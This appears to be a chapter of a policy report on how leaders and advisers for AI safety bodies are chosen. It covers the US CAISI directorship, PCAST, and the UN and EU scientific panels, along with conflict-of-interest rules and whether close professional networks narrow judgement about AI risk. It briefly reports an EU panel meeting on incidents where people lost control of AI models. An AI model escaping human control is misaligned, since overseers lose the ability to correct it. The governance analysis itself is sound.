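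The Commerce Department's account was blander. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department had selected Fall while Burns was still joining. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

These accounts differ over whether Burns ever held the post. Asking him to resign implies that he did, and the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes a director who was "hired and then fired within days". The department's wording implies that he hadn't properly started. The Daily Signal, the conservative news site that published Mitchell's article, corrected its earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI. The correction fits the department's version, but it could also mean that he might have stayed in another job.

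The department gave no motive, so the accounts don't conflict on that point. The Post's explanation fits the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon at the time. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two sides were in court. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the White House had at one point considered an executive order to remove the company from government systems entirely.

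Later articles repeated the Post's story without confirming it. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, for example, attributes the explanation to reports at the time. By 1 May the White House was moving towards a truce with Anthropic because agencies wanted to use Mythos, the company's powerful new model. If the department had chosen Burns a month or two later, the same objection might have been weaker or easier to overcome.

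The surprise in the Post's account is odd, because Burns's job at Anthropic was on his LinkedIn profile and the Commerce Department could hardly have chosen him without knowing about it. Either the department didn't consult the White House, or it consulted one office and a different one objected. Either way, the government failed to communicate internally, which doesn't reflect on Burns.

A late veto does more harm than an early one. Burns had presumably given up a well-paid job, and the next researcher the department approaches will know what happened to him. Most people who know how to test the most advanced models learned at a few companies or at nonprofits that work with them. If former Anthropic staff are ruled out, the department loses a good part of that group, and some of the others may decide the job isn't worth the risk.

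### Chris Fall's three months

Fall was a politically safer choice. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior jobs at the Office of Naval Research, and then spent more than three years as a vice president of MITRE, a nonprofit that does technology research. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he was a senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary just before his appointment. The Commerce Department had turned from an outsider to someone already working for it, much as OpenAI often fills safety jobs with its own staff.

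Officials who had worked with Fall could judge him better than a stranger could, and he had already passed whatever checks the administration applied. He seems to have lacked direct experience of testing large AI models, since his background was mainly in managing scientific research. That may have been a reasonable trade for an organisation that had its own technical staff and needed someone the White House would listen to.

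Fall doesn't seem to have had that influence. Axios reported in June that he was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated abroad and imposed export controls on Anthropic. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws across federal agencies. According to NDTV, the named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

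Fall resigned on 20 July, and the administration didn't explain why. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment had always been temporary. When the department appointed him in April, its spokesman called him "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and the statement Mitchell quoted didn't mention a time limit. Officials may have agreed privately that he would serve only until they found someone else. But the official's claim appeared only after Fall had resigned, so it's weaker evidence than an announcement of an interim director in April would have been.

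### An acting director and two White House officials

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became director of NIST at the end of June. Three weeks later he also became acting director of CAISI, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, and an official said Raman had already been reviewing candidates. In early November, the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent leader. The center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

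Raman is therefore responsible for both NIST and the center, but others may have more influence over the center's work. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Burns lost the job. Lutnick may have wanted to avoid another surprise, but the timing alone can't show that. A White House official explained the planned move differently, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the center's leadership needed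 to be closer to the White House.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, gave the Associated Press a similar account. They said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the administration might alter or play down test results to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had also stopped publishing its test reports, and in August Congress began asking why.

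Leaving a post unfilled can serve the same purpose as a veto. If the White House can direct the staff informally, it has less need to agree on a director, and a director with a strong reputation might resist such direction. There is no evidence that anyone is delaying the appointment for this reason. Recruitment may be difficult after one director lasted a few days and the next three months.

### Which hiring rules applied

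When the Commerce Department announced Christiano's and Fall's appointments, it didn't name the legal authority it had used, nor did it do so when it explained what had happened with Burns. In principle, it could have held a full competition, used direct hire (which still requires public notice), or filled an excepted or political post without a competition.

VentureBeat called Christiano's post non-political. If that was right, the department could have filled it by any route except the political ones. The anonymous source's complaint that nobody knew about him in advance isn't good evidence that officials broke a rule, because agencies don't normally tell staff who has applied, even in a full competition. The relevant fact is whether the department had advertised the post.

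In 2026, the department replaced Burns with Fall within days, far too quickly for a new competition. Fall could have been the runner-up in an earlier competition that Burns won, but nothing in the department's statements suggests that. Fall was already working for the department, so a discretionary appointment or a simple transfer is much more likely. The government's online list of policy and supporting positions may show how Fall was appointed, since it gives the type of appointment for the posts it covers.

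In a normal competition for the 2026 vacancy, the department would have advertised the job, checked who was eligible, and assessed and ranked the applicants. The May 2025 hiring plan would have required at least one technical or alternative assessment. An assessment focused on testing AI models might well have favoured Burns, while one focused on running a government research organisation might have favoured Fall. The department would have had to decide which skills it wanted before it knew which candidate the White House preferred.

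A competition would not have made the winner's job much more secure. New federal employees generally have little protection against dismissal in their first year, and political appointees serve only as long as the administration wants them. But if the department had ranked Burns first, officials who wanted him out would have had to explain why they were overruling a documented result.

### Process, opinions or a conflict of interest

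Someone who calls a candidate unsuitable may mean that the department chose him unfairly, that his opinions would distort his work, or that he has a personal interest in the outcome. One way to tell these apart is to imagine one problem fixed and ask whether the objection would remain.

The main objection to Christiano's appointment was probably to his presumed opinions. The fear VentureBeat reported was mainly about his association with effective altruism and longtermism. If the department had advertised the job and he had won it in open competition, that would have answered the complaint about a rushed process but not this fear.

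One version of that objection is reasonable. The head of testing helps decide which dangers to test for first, and someone who worries mainly about human extinction might neglect more ordinary harms. But the president had already ordered the institute to work on national security risks, so Christiano had less freedom to set priorities than the complaint implied. The best remedy would be to publish the methods, so that scientists who disagree with him can repeat the tests, and to appoint colleagues with other priorities. On the same day, Raimondo also appointed Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, to bring in the views of civil society. Excluding people who take catastrophic risk seriously would be a poor remedy, because they are the most likely to have learned how to test for it.

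VentureBeat's sources seem to have overlooked a stronger objection. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI and served as a trustee of Anthropic's trust, and he would be testing both companies' models. He had also launched the project that became METR, which the institute might one day want to work with. He gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust to take the government job, which removed the most obvious conflict. Under federal ethics rules, officials should also stay out of matters involving an organisation they served in the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency approves.

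The same rules could have dealt with much of the concern about Burns. He could have sold any Anthropic shares and left decisions about the company to a deputy for a year. That would have kept him out of a large part of the job, since Anthropic is one of the few companies at the frontier. The department might reasonably have preferred someone without that problem, but it knew where he worked before it chose him. No published account mentions anyone offering him these conditions before dropping him.

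That makes it less likely that an ordinary conflict of interest was the main objection. According to the Post, the problem was his connection to Anthropic, with which the administration was in a bitter dispute. At a congressional hearing about a week after Burns lost the position, Hegseth said that Anthropic was run by an "ideological lunatic". Officials who thought this about the company may have assumed that its former researchers shared its outlook. If so, they judged Burns by the people he had worked with, much as the NIST staff had reportedly judged Christiano. Neither set of reports cites anything the candidate had said or done that his opponents disliked.

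An administration may choose political appointees partly for their loyalty, so if CAISI's director is a political post, the White House was entitled to object to Burns. But it should have objected before the department offered him the job, which requires settling in advance who must approve a candidate. If the post is meant to be technical and nonpartisan, officials should not infer a candidate's views from a former employer.

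Fall attracted no comparable public objection to his views or financial interests. The weakness was in how the department chose him, which it seems to have done in days without comparing him with anyone except Burns. An advertised search and a published term of office would have fixed that and made clear whether his appointment was meant to be temporary. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make the center a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk. Such a law would make the center harder to abolish, but it would protect the director only if it also set out how to choose one and on what grounds the administration could remove them.

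## Appointment to advisory panels

Members of an advisory panel mostly write reports, whereas the director of CAISI can decide what its staff test. Officials still consult panels on serious questions. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force agreed in October 2026 to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. The task force has only 120 days for its own work, so it will probably have to rely on the council's current members.

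President Trump chose those members. Two other panels that began work in 2026, one at the United Nations and one at the European Union, drew their members from people who had answered an open call. Comparing the three helps show how much an open call keeps personal connections out of the selection.

| | PCAST (United States) | UN scientific panel on AI | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose members | No public procedure announced | Candidates apply; member states may nominate | Candidates apply; a public authority may vouch for their expertise |
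| Criteria | Distinguished people from outside government, with diverse expertise | Expertise in AI, a view across disciplines, balance by region and gender | A PhD or equivalent, scientific impact, independence from AI providers, nationality quotas |
| Who decides | The president | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names; the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission |
| Conflict rules | Federal ethics law, which allows waivers | Members must disclose their interests | No job or contract with an AI provider; public declarations of interests |
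| Membership | 13 named in March 2026, one of them a university scientist | 40 people from 37 countries | 60 people, 49 of them from the EU, Iceland or Norway |

### The president's council

Every president since Franklin Roosevelt has had some version of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*. Trump re-established it by executive order in January 2025, with up to 24 members. His science adviser and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency get seats automatically. He appoints the others from outside the federal government, and the White House's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025) requires them to have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation". A White House fact sheet issued with the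 order, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), promised leading scientists and technologists from industry, academia and government.

Trump named the first 13 outside members on 25 March 2026. Seven have run or founded large technology companies: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell, Sergey Brin of Google, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam and David Friedberg are investors who have founded companies, and Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy start-ups. The only university researcher is John Martinis, a physicist in California who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize.

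According to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*, 19 of the 28 members of Biden's council, excluding its chairs, were academic researchers. The new panel differs almost as sharply from the council in Trump's first term, when 7 of the 13 members were academic scientists.

The White House described the new members as the nation's "foremost luminaries" in science and technology, and assigned the council to study what emerging technologies mean for American workers. David Sacks, the investor who co-chairs the council, wrote that it would help America win in AI. The 2025 order gave a more combative reason for reviving the council. According to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*, the order claimed that "ideological dogmas" were threatening science by putting group identity above individual achievement.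 An administration that believes this about universities might well prefer advisers who have built companies.

Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Scientific American that the list was about what he would expect. Councils have usually reflected the president's priorities, and this president's priorities are AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. Executives in those industries know things that few professors do, such as how long it takes to build a data centre and what limits the supply of chips.

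That is a good argument for including industry, but a weaker one for choosing its chief executives. Taylor (2026) points out in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that previous presidents generally chose chief technology officers and heads of research as their industry members. In Trump's first term, only two members were chief executives. A chip company's head of research knows at least as much about chips as its chief executive, and usually has less money at stake in the government's decisions about them.

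Critics also objected to gaps in the council's expertise. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that it had no biologist, which he thought left the country badly prepared for an age of biotechnology. His complaint became more pressing in October, when the task force included biosecurity in the report it wanted. Friedberg invests in biotechnology and Ehrsam runs a neurotechnology company, but that isn't the same as having studied dangerous pathogens. Subcommittees do most of the council's work, and staff at a federally funded research centre largely prepare its reports, but the members still have to judge whether a draft on biosecurity is any good.

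The White House promised more appointments soon. Evans counted 11 free seats, but the order includes the two officials in the limit of 24, which would leave nine. It isn't clear whether anyone has filled them. Sacks, who had a seat because he was Trump's AI adviser, gave up that job earlier in 2026 but remained co-chair, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

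Some of the appointees' ties are public. Friedberg and Sacks present a podcast together, and Sacks was well placed to suggest names. Friedberg had also founded a successful farm-technology company, so someone else could have suggested him. DeWitte's company, Oklo, has a deal to supply nuclear power for Zuckerberg's data centres. Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*, though their leaders are so well known that a president would hardly need a donation to think of them. The White House's announcement doesn't reveal who recommended the members or who else Trump considered. These ties show that several members had access to the people choosing, but not that this access got them their seats.

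### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to write a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Governments receive the report but don't have to act on it.

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* accepted applications for panel seats from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Applicants completed an online form and emailed a CV of up to three pages. The call asked for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field and barred UN employees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation. Members serve for three years without pay, which suits people whose employers will give them the time.

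More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 was appointed, which makes the panel considerably more selective than MATS. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's telecommunications agency, digital technology office, and education and science agency (UNESCO) reviewed the candidates. He recommended 40 people on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed them for a term that began on 12 February.

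Guterres sent the Assembly exactly as many names as there were seats, so most of the choosing was over by the time governments considered the list. Neither his statement nor the United Nations' *FAQ* gives a vote count or mentions an objection, but the UN had little reason to publicize a split on the day it announced the panel, so how states voted is unclear. The FAQ does record that states adopted the resolution creating the panel by consensus, but that was months before anyone knew who would sit on it.

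Governments could also influence the result, because the reviewers had to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. This is sponsorship written into the rules, with a ministry in the role of Hannah's supervisor. It could help a good candidate from a small country whom no reviewer had heard of, or a candidate nominated mainly for being on good terms with the minister. Five weeks isn't long to persuade a foreign ministry to nominate you, so people who already knew somebody there had an advantage. The FAQ doesn't identify which of the 40 had a government's backing or explain how much it counted.

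The geographical rule clearly affected the panel's membership. The 40 members come from 37 countries, according to the list published by IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. Nineteen are women and 21 are men. China, Germany and the United States have two each. A private search by AI researchers in California or London would have been unlikely to find any of the three members from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. At their first meeting the members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who has won the Nobel Peace Prize.

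### The EU panel

The EU's panel has more influence over companies than the other two. It supports enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, focusing on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. If a simple majority of members believe that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, they can send a formal alert to the AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models within the European Commission. An expert working on a task can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company if a third of the members support the request. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of models.

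The European Commission set the appointment rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) before it opened the call for candidates on 16 June 2025. Candidates had until 14 September to apply, more than twice as long as the UN allowed. They sent a CV, a statement of up to two pages on what they could contribute, and a declaration of interests. They needed a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and proven expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model testing, cybersecurity and measuring the computing power used in training. They could also attach a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise, a milder version of the UN's state nominations.

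Each of the 27 EU countries should have between one and three members on the panel, as should Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the wider European Economic Area. This applies only if suitable people apply and the panel still covers the subjects it needs. Citizens of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one whose gender is less well represented.

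The Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026. The published list includes 49 nationals of the countries covered by the quota, one more than the minimum of 48. Every eligible country except Liechtenstein has a member. Seven countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) have the maximum of three, so the limit may well have kept out strong candidates from those countries. The 11 members from outside the quota countries include two Americans, two Canadians and two Britons.

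These rules give the Commission less freedom than Trump had. It couldn't have appointed 12 executives and a physicist, because the executives would have failed the independence test and most of the countries would have had no representative. But the Commission's staff still decided who was best among the eligible candidates, and its announcements omit the number of applicants and the candidates' scores.

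Industry advises on the AI Act through a separate body, the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day. The forum includes companies and start-ups alongside academics and campaign groups, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Officials who hear from a company through the forum know whose interests it represents. PCAST combines expert advice with industry representation. Its members are supposed to supply expert judgement, but most of them also run or own businesses that the advice could affect.

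### One adviser under three sets of conflict rules

Suppose Hannah's old supervisor is now a professor who advises OpenAI one day a week and owns shares in a chip company. He wants to join an advisory panel but isn't sure which one would accept him.

He couldn't join the EU panel while doing the OpenAI work. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) bars members from being employed by an AI provider or having a contract with one, either when they apply or during their term. If he gave up the work first, he could apply, but he would still have to declare it, because the declaration covers jobs, advisory work and research funding over the previous five years. The regulation narrows the ban on contracts to relationships that could affect a member's independence, so a paid ChatGPT subscription presumably wouldn't disqualify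 him.

The shares wouldn't rule him out. He would have to declare them if they were above a set value, and officials would then decide whether they amounted to a conflict. The Commission can appoint someone without conditions, keep them out of particular discussions and votes, or turn them down. If it appointed him, it would publish his form on its website, but it asks search engines not to list these forms, so a journalist wouldn't find his by searching for his name.

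Members of the UN's AI panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Working in industry evidently doesn't disqualify candidates, since the panel includes people from the private sector and the open call excluded only the UN's own staff. In its published explanation, the UN doesn't commit to making the disclosures public, and without them outsiders can't tell whether it handled a conflict well.

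PCAST comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* lists it under the Department of Energy. The conflict-of-interest rules for a PCAST member depend on the member's legal status. A criminal law forbids special government employees to take part in any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, but it doesn't apply to members who represent an outside interest. The NIH's *Overview of the Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees*, written for the agency's advisers, explains that some ethics rules are looser for these employees than for ordinary officials. Trump's order refers to both "distinguished individuals" and "representatives" of sectors outside government, and the announcement of the 13 members doesn't specify which they are.

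If the supervisor were a special government employee, he could probably join a general discussion of how to train more engineers. Recommending a specific rule on exports of his company's chips would be much riskier. Under *Individual Waivers* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency could still give him a waiver by certifying that its need for his services outweighed the potential for a conflict of interest. The White House's announcement of the members doesn't mention any waivers.

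Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that nearly every council member had a direct financial stake in the policies the council would advise on. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) includes every member, but its details support a count of 11. Seven lead, led or founded technology companies whose income depends on AI, two invest in AI companies, and two run energy companies and hope to power data centres. Friedberg, whose firm invests in farming and biotechnology, and Martinis, who co-founded a quantum computing company, have a much weaker connection to AI. If the other 11 stepped aside from a decision about AI companies, only these two would be left to make it.

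The EU's rules are the strictest of the three, and they keep the people who know most about the newest models off the panel, because those people work for the companies that make them. The Commission can partly make up for this by appointing former employees, such as Miles Brundage from OpenAI. The ban also covers a member's own contracts. A researcher at a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI might have no personal contract with the company, though she would have to declare on the form any support her organisation has received from it. The distinction between personal contracts and support for an organisation is likely to matter more now that OpenAI has invited four outside organisations to assess its models from the inside.

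The EU form also leaves out most of the relationships through which sponsorship works. Its family section covers partners, children and parents. If Hannah and her supervisor both joined the panel, neither would have to name the other, though either could do so under "other relevant information". Open Philanthropy's internal policy, by contrast, covered mentors and mentees. The Commission publishes members' CVs, so a careful reader might notice that the two had worked in the same laboratory, but wouldn't learn that one had supervised the other or encouraged her to apply.

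### Five members with a link to one centre

Three members of the EU panel, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, belong to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the nature and effects of AI, according to the University of Cambridge. Two others, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to belong to the centre. The current members make up 5% of the panel, and all five make up just over 8%. The panel nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair, but the five could have supplied only five of the 31 votes he needed.

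Five seems a lot for one centre, especially one outside the EU. Whether it is depends on how many qualified people from the centre applied, which nobody outside the Commission knows. Suppose 600 applicants met the criteria and the Commission filled the 60 seats from them at random. If 10 of the 600 were current members of the centre, it could have expected one seat, and its chance of getting three or more would have been about 7%. If 30 were, it could have expected three seats.

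Even the 7% is less suspicious than it sounds, because the centre came to notice only after the results were known. Suppose 20 centres had each put forward 10 qualified people. The chance that at least one of them would get three or more seats is roughly:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.77

About three times out of four, then, a purely random draw would produce a centre that looked favoured, and anyone who checked the best-represented centre would find it.

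The Commission wanted people who study how to test general-purpose models, how people might lose control of them and how to measure the computing power behind them. Few universities have more than one or two such specialists, and they tend to work together. A panel of the best people in a small subject will therefore include several colleagues even if the judges don't know any of them. The two former members are even weaker evidence, because the announcement doesn't give the dates they were at the centre.

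The Cambridge figures show that some members share a professional background. They can't establish that anyone at the centre recommended a colleague or that a reviewer was influenced by knowing someone there. The first person at the centre to hear about the call may also have forwarded it to everyone else there and helped them with their statements, while an equally good researcher working alone in Zagreb might have missed the deadline. An open call doesn't prevent that kind of help, and it would be absurd to forbid it.

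### Other shared affiliations

Other institutions besides Cambridge have announced appointments to the panel. Ten of the 60 members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* confirms that three of them, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, have posts at the same institute in Germany.

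Counting each person once, 14 members in these announcements have a link to the Cambridge centre, ELLIS or both, or 23% of the panel. (Hernández-Orallo is on both lists, and all three people from the Max Planck institute are on the ELLIS list.) This count is a minimum because it relies on organisations announcing their own people. It would miss two members who had worked at the same think tank if the think tank had never published anything about it. The members' published declarations would allow a fuller count, because each should list the person's posts over the previous five years. Someone could use the employers and dates to count the pairs of members who had worked in the same place at the same time.

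The affiliations in the 14 also differ greatly in kind. Apart from the three at the Max Planck institute, the ELLIS members work in seven different places, from Linköping to Gdańsk, and some may barely know each other. ELLIS membership may reflect a researcher's reputation more than her friendships. Three people in one institute, or three in one Cambridge centre, are much more likely to have discussed their applications.

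The nationality quotas didn't prevent either cluster. The five people with Cambridge links are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, and the three at the Max Planck institute are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese. Mantas Mazeika counts as Lithuanian, although he works for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit based in the United States (CAIS 2026). Nationality quotas spread seats among countries, but researchers move around so much that the seats can still be concentrated in a few institutions. The UN's limit of two members per affiliation addresses this more directly. Under that rule, the Cambridge centre and the Max Planck institute would each have lost a member if each were counted as a single affiliation. The EU could easily adopt the same limit, though it might then have to turn down the third-best expert in Europe because the best two work at the same institution.

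### How much the open calls changed

Both open calls gave people without connections a chance that PCAST's procedure doesn't seem to have offered. A professor in Burkina Faso could apply to the UN, and a Maltese researcher to the EU panel, without knowing anyone at either body. But both bodies also had rules on nationality and gender, so it is hard to say whether the open calls or the rules did more to widen the membership. An open call alone might have produced a panel drawn mostly from a few famous universities, while quotas alone might have produced one full of people whom governments already knew.

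Well-known people also do well in open calls. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one, and he had been one of the most cited AI researchers for years before either existed. Both bodies asked for outstanding expertise, so there was nothing improper in his selection. But reviewers of 2,600 applications can't spend long on each, since reading each one once for 15 minutes would take 650 hours. A familiar name or employer is a convenient shortcut, and reviewers may need more than 15 minutes to recognize equally good work by a lone researcher.

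The Commission already has the data for a better test. Under its rules, qualified candidates who are not appointed go on a reserve list, which serves the same purpose as the MATS waiting list. If the Commission published how many people on that list came from each institution, without naming them, outsiders could compare the centre's share of seats with its share of qualified applicants. If the shares were similar, the centre's number of seats would need little further explanation. If the centre had 5% of the seats and 1% of the qualified applicants, the Commission could check whether its reviewers had scored the centre's applicants higher and whether any reviewer had worked with them. The Commission keeps applicants' data only for the panel's term of office, so it would have to do this by about the middle of 2028.

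## Whether close networks narrow judgement about AI risk

Several members of the EU panel have worked in the same Cambridge centre or German institute. This matters to policy mainly if people who trained together also think alike about risk. If they do, choosing people through contacts affects the views of a panel or safety team as well as its membership.

### How vouching could shape beliefs

During her fellowship, Hannah suspects that her mentor overestimates the chance that AI systems will deceive their testers. She could write a paper about it, but she will need a reference from him in the autumn, and most of the employers who trust his word share his view, so she picks a safer topic. Nobody has threatened her, and he might have welcomed the paper.

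People who believe that close networks narrow judgement also point to influences that start before anyone needs a reference, such as newcomers reading the same few books and forums. Referees then recommend people whose reasoning seems sound to them, which usually means people who reason as they do. An official who consults several experts from one circle may also mistake a repeated opinion for independent confirmation. For example, when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers worked at OpenAI.

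Some simple statistics show how much a shared circle could matter. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a risk, all equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is as good as the average of this many independent advisers:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure, ten advisers are worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones, and twenty are worth only 1.9. Adding one equally good adviser whose errors are unrelated to the others' would raise the figure from 1.8 to 2.8, as long as the official gave that adviser's view enough weight. Nobody seems to have estimated the real correlation for AI safety experts. The formula concerns shared errors, not shared opinions, and agreement is not a problem when experts agree because they have all understood the evidence.

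The evidence for the argument is strong at the beginning and runs out before the end:

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Many people in the field work for, fund, live with or marry one another | Observed, in disclosures, CVs and press reports |
| Many of them read the same books and forums | Observed |
| Mentors influence which methods junior researchers use | Reported by a few researchers about their own advisers |
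| Junior researchers hide disagreement to protect a reference | Inferred from their incentives |
| People hired through contacts judge risk differently | Inferred |
| Decisions about AI are worse as a result | Inferred |

### A study of the field's culture

The main study is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues. They describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Like ethnographers, they set out to describe how the group works rather than to test a hypothesis. They looked at four places where its ideas develop and spread: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that members hold enough posts in companies, universities and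 policy organisations to keep influencing the debate.

Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that her team's project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting a lot of money into a community that was already close-knit. The team began by looking at grants from his charity, the Future Fund, and at the careers site 80,000 Hours, according to Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The site favoured problems that were important, solvable and neglected, and argued that AI safety was all three. It also listed jobs at AI companies and in the UK government, so a reader could be persuaded that a risk mattered and then find work on it through the same site.

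On the forums, people posted research without peer review and quickly built on each other's posts. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had also seen users suggest leaving out or playing down a connection to effective altruism. She didn't say how often this happened, but the charge is more serious than insularity because the practice would stop outsiders from noticing that several apparently separate voices came from one movement.

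The Future Fund (2022) announced a competition with large prizes for analysis that substantially changed its estimates of how likely people were to lose control of AI, or of when advanced AI would arrive. It also offered smaller prizes for critiques of existing assumptions, and planned to have superforecasters, people with excellent records in prediction contests, help with the judging. Offering money to be proved wrong suggests that the fund was not trying to enforce agreement. But it also chose the questions, so someone who thought the real problem was biased hiring software would have had little to enter. The fund closed after Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, went bankrupt.

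The study has no comparison group. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other communities, such as AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms. Academic economists also share textbooks, seminars and a few influential referees, so we can't tell from this study whether AI safety is unusually closed for a specialism.

Selection is also hard to separate from influence. The paper opens with an imaginary student who cares about the ethics of technology, looks for like-minded people, joins a group that reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI that outthinks humans) and ends up building language models at a company. Her concern about technology came first, but the group turned it towards AI. Some real members were probably worried about extinction before they met anyone in the field, but the study doesn't show how many.

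The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power, and the editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Some of the papers had struggled to find a publisher, partly because earlier reviewers thought they generalised too much about people. The editors saw this as resistance to criticism within computing, and they may be right. Still, contributors with similar views checked each other's work, which is much the same weakness that Ahmed and colleagues see in AI safety.

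Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed in the field were very earnest, that not all identified as effective altruists, and that the community was very divided over regulation. More recently, in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimated that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential figures in AI came from AI safety. She worries that readers will mistake their views for a consensus. That is a large share for such a small field, but it still leaves plenty of room on the lists for people with other views.

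### Sixty people and forty organisations

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) examines the companies that build the most advanced models. Its network diagram links about 60 named people in important leadership roles and about 40 organisations through relationships such as jobs, research collaborations and investments. OpenAI is at the centre, and many of its early researchers came from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups.

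Early in the paper, Fletcher and Khan hypothesize that if the same small group of workers moves between a few labs, the labs' habits will converge, including how they evaluate models and talk about safety. Later they write that the network "confirms" their earlier observation, that the industry is "deeply insular", and that the industry's safety assumptions are those of one culturally homogeneous group.

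The data support only the narrower conclusion that many prominent leaders have worked at the same few labs. The chapter relies on the look of the graph and doesn't measure how dense it is compared with other industries. It also doesn't explain how Fletcher and Khan chose the 60 people, which matters a great deal. Suppose a lab has hired 1,000 people, 50 from its rivals and 950 from universities and other companies. A graph of only the 50 would make the lab look closed, although 95% of its staff came from elsewhere. A better test would include all the staff who joined in a given year, or compare the leaders with those of another young industry.

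The network also records people's jobs but not their opinions, and the history that accompanies it includes a major disagreement about risk. Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI and left because they disagreed with its approach to safety. According to Fletcher and Khan, safety-minded people have since tended to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people have tended to stay or return. If so, years at the same company did not give these colleagues the same view of risk.

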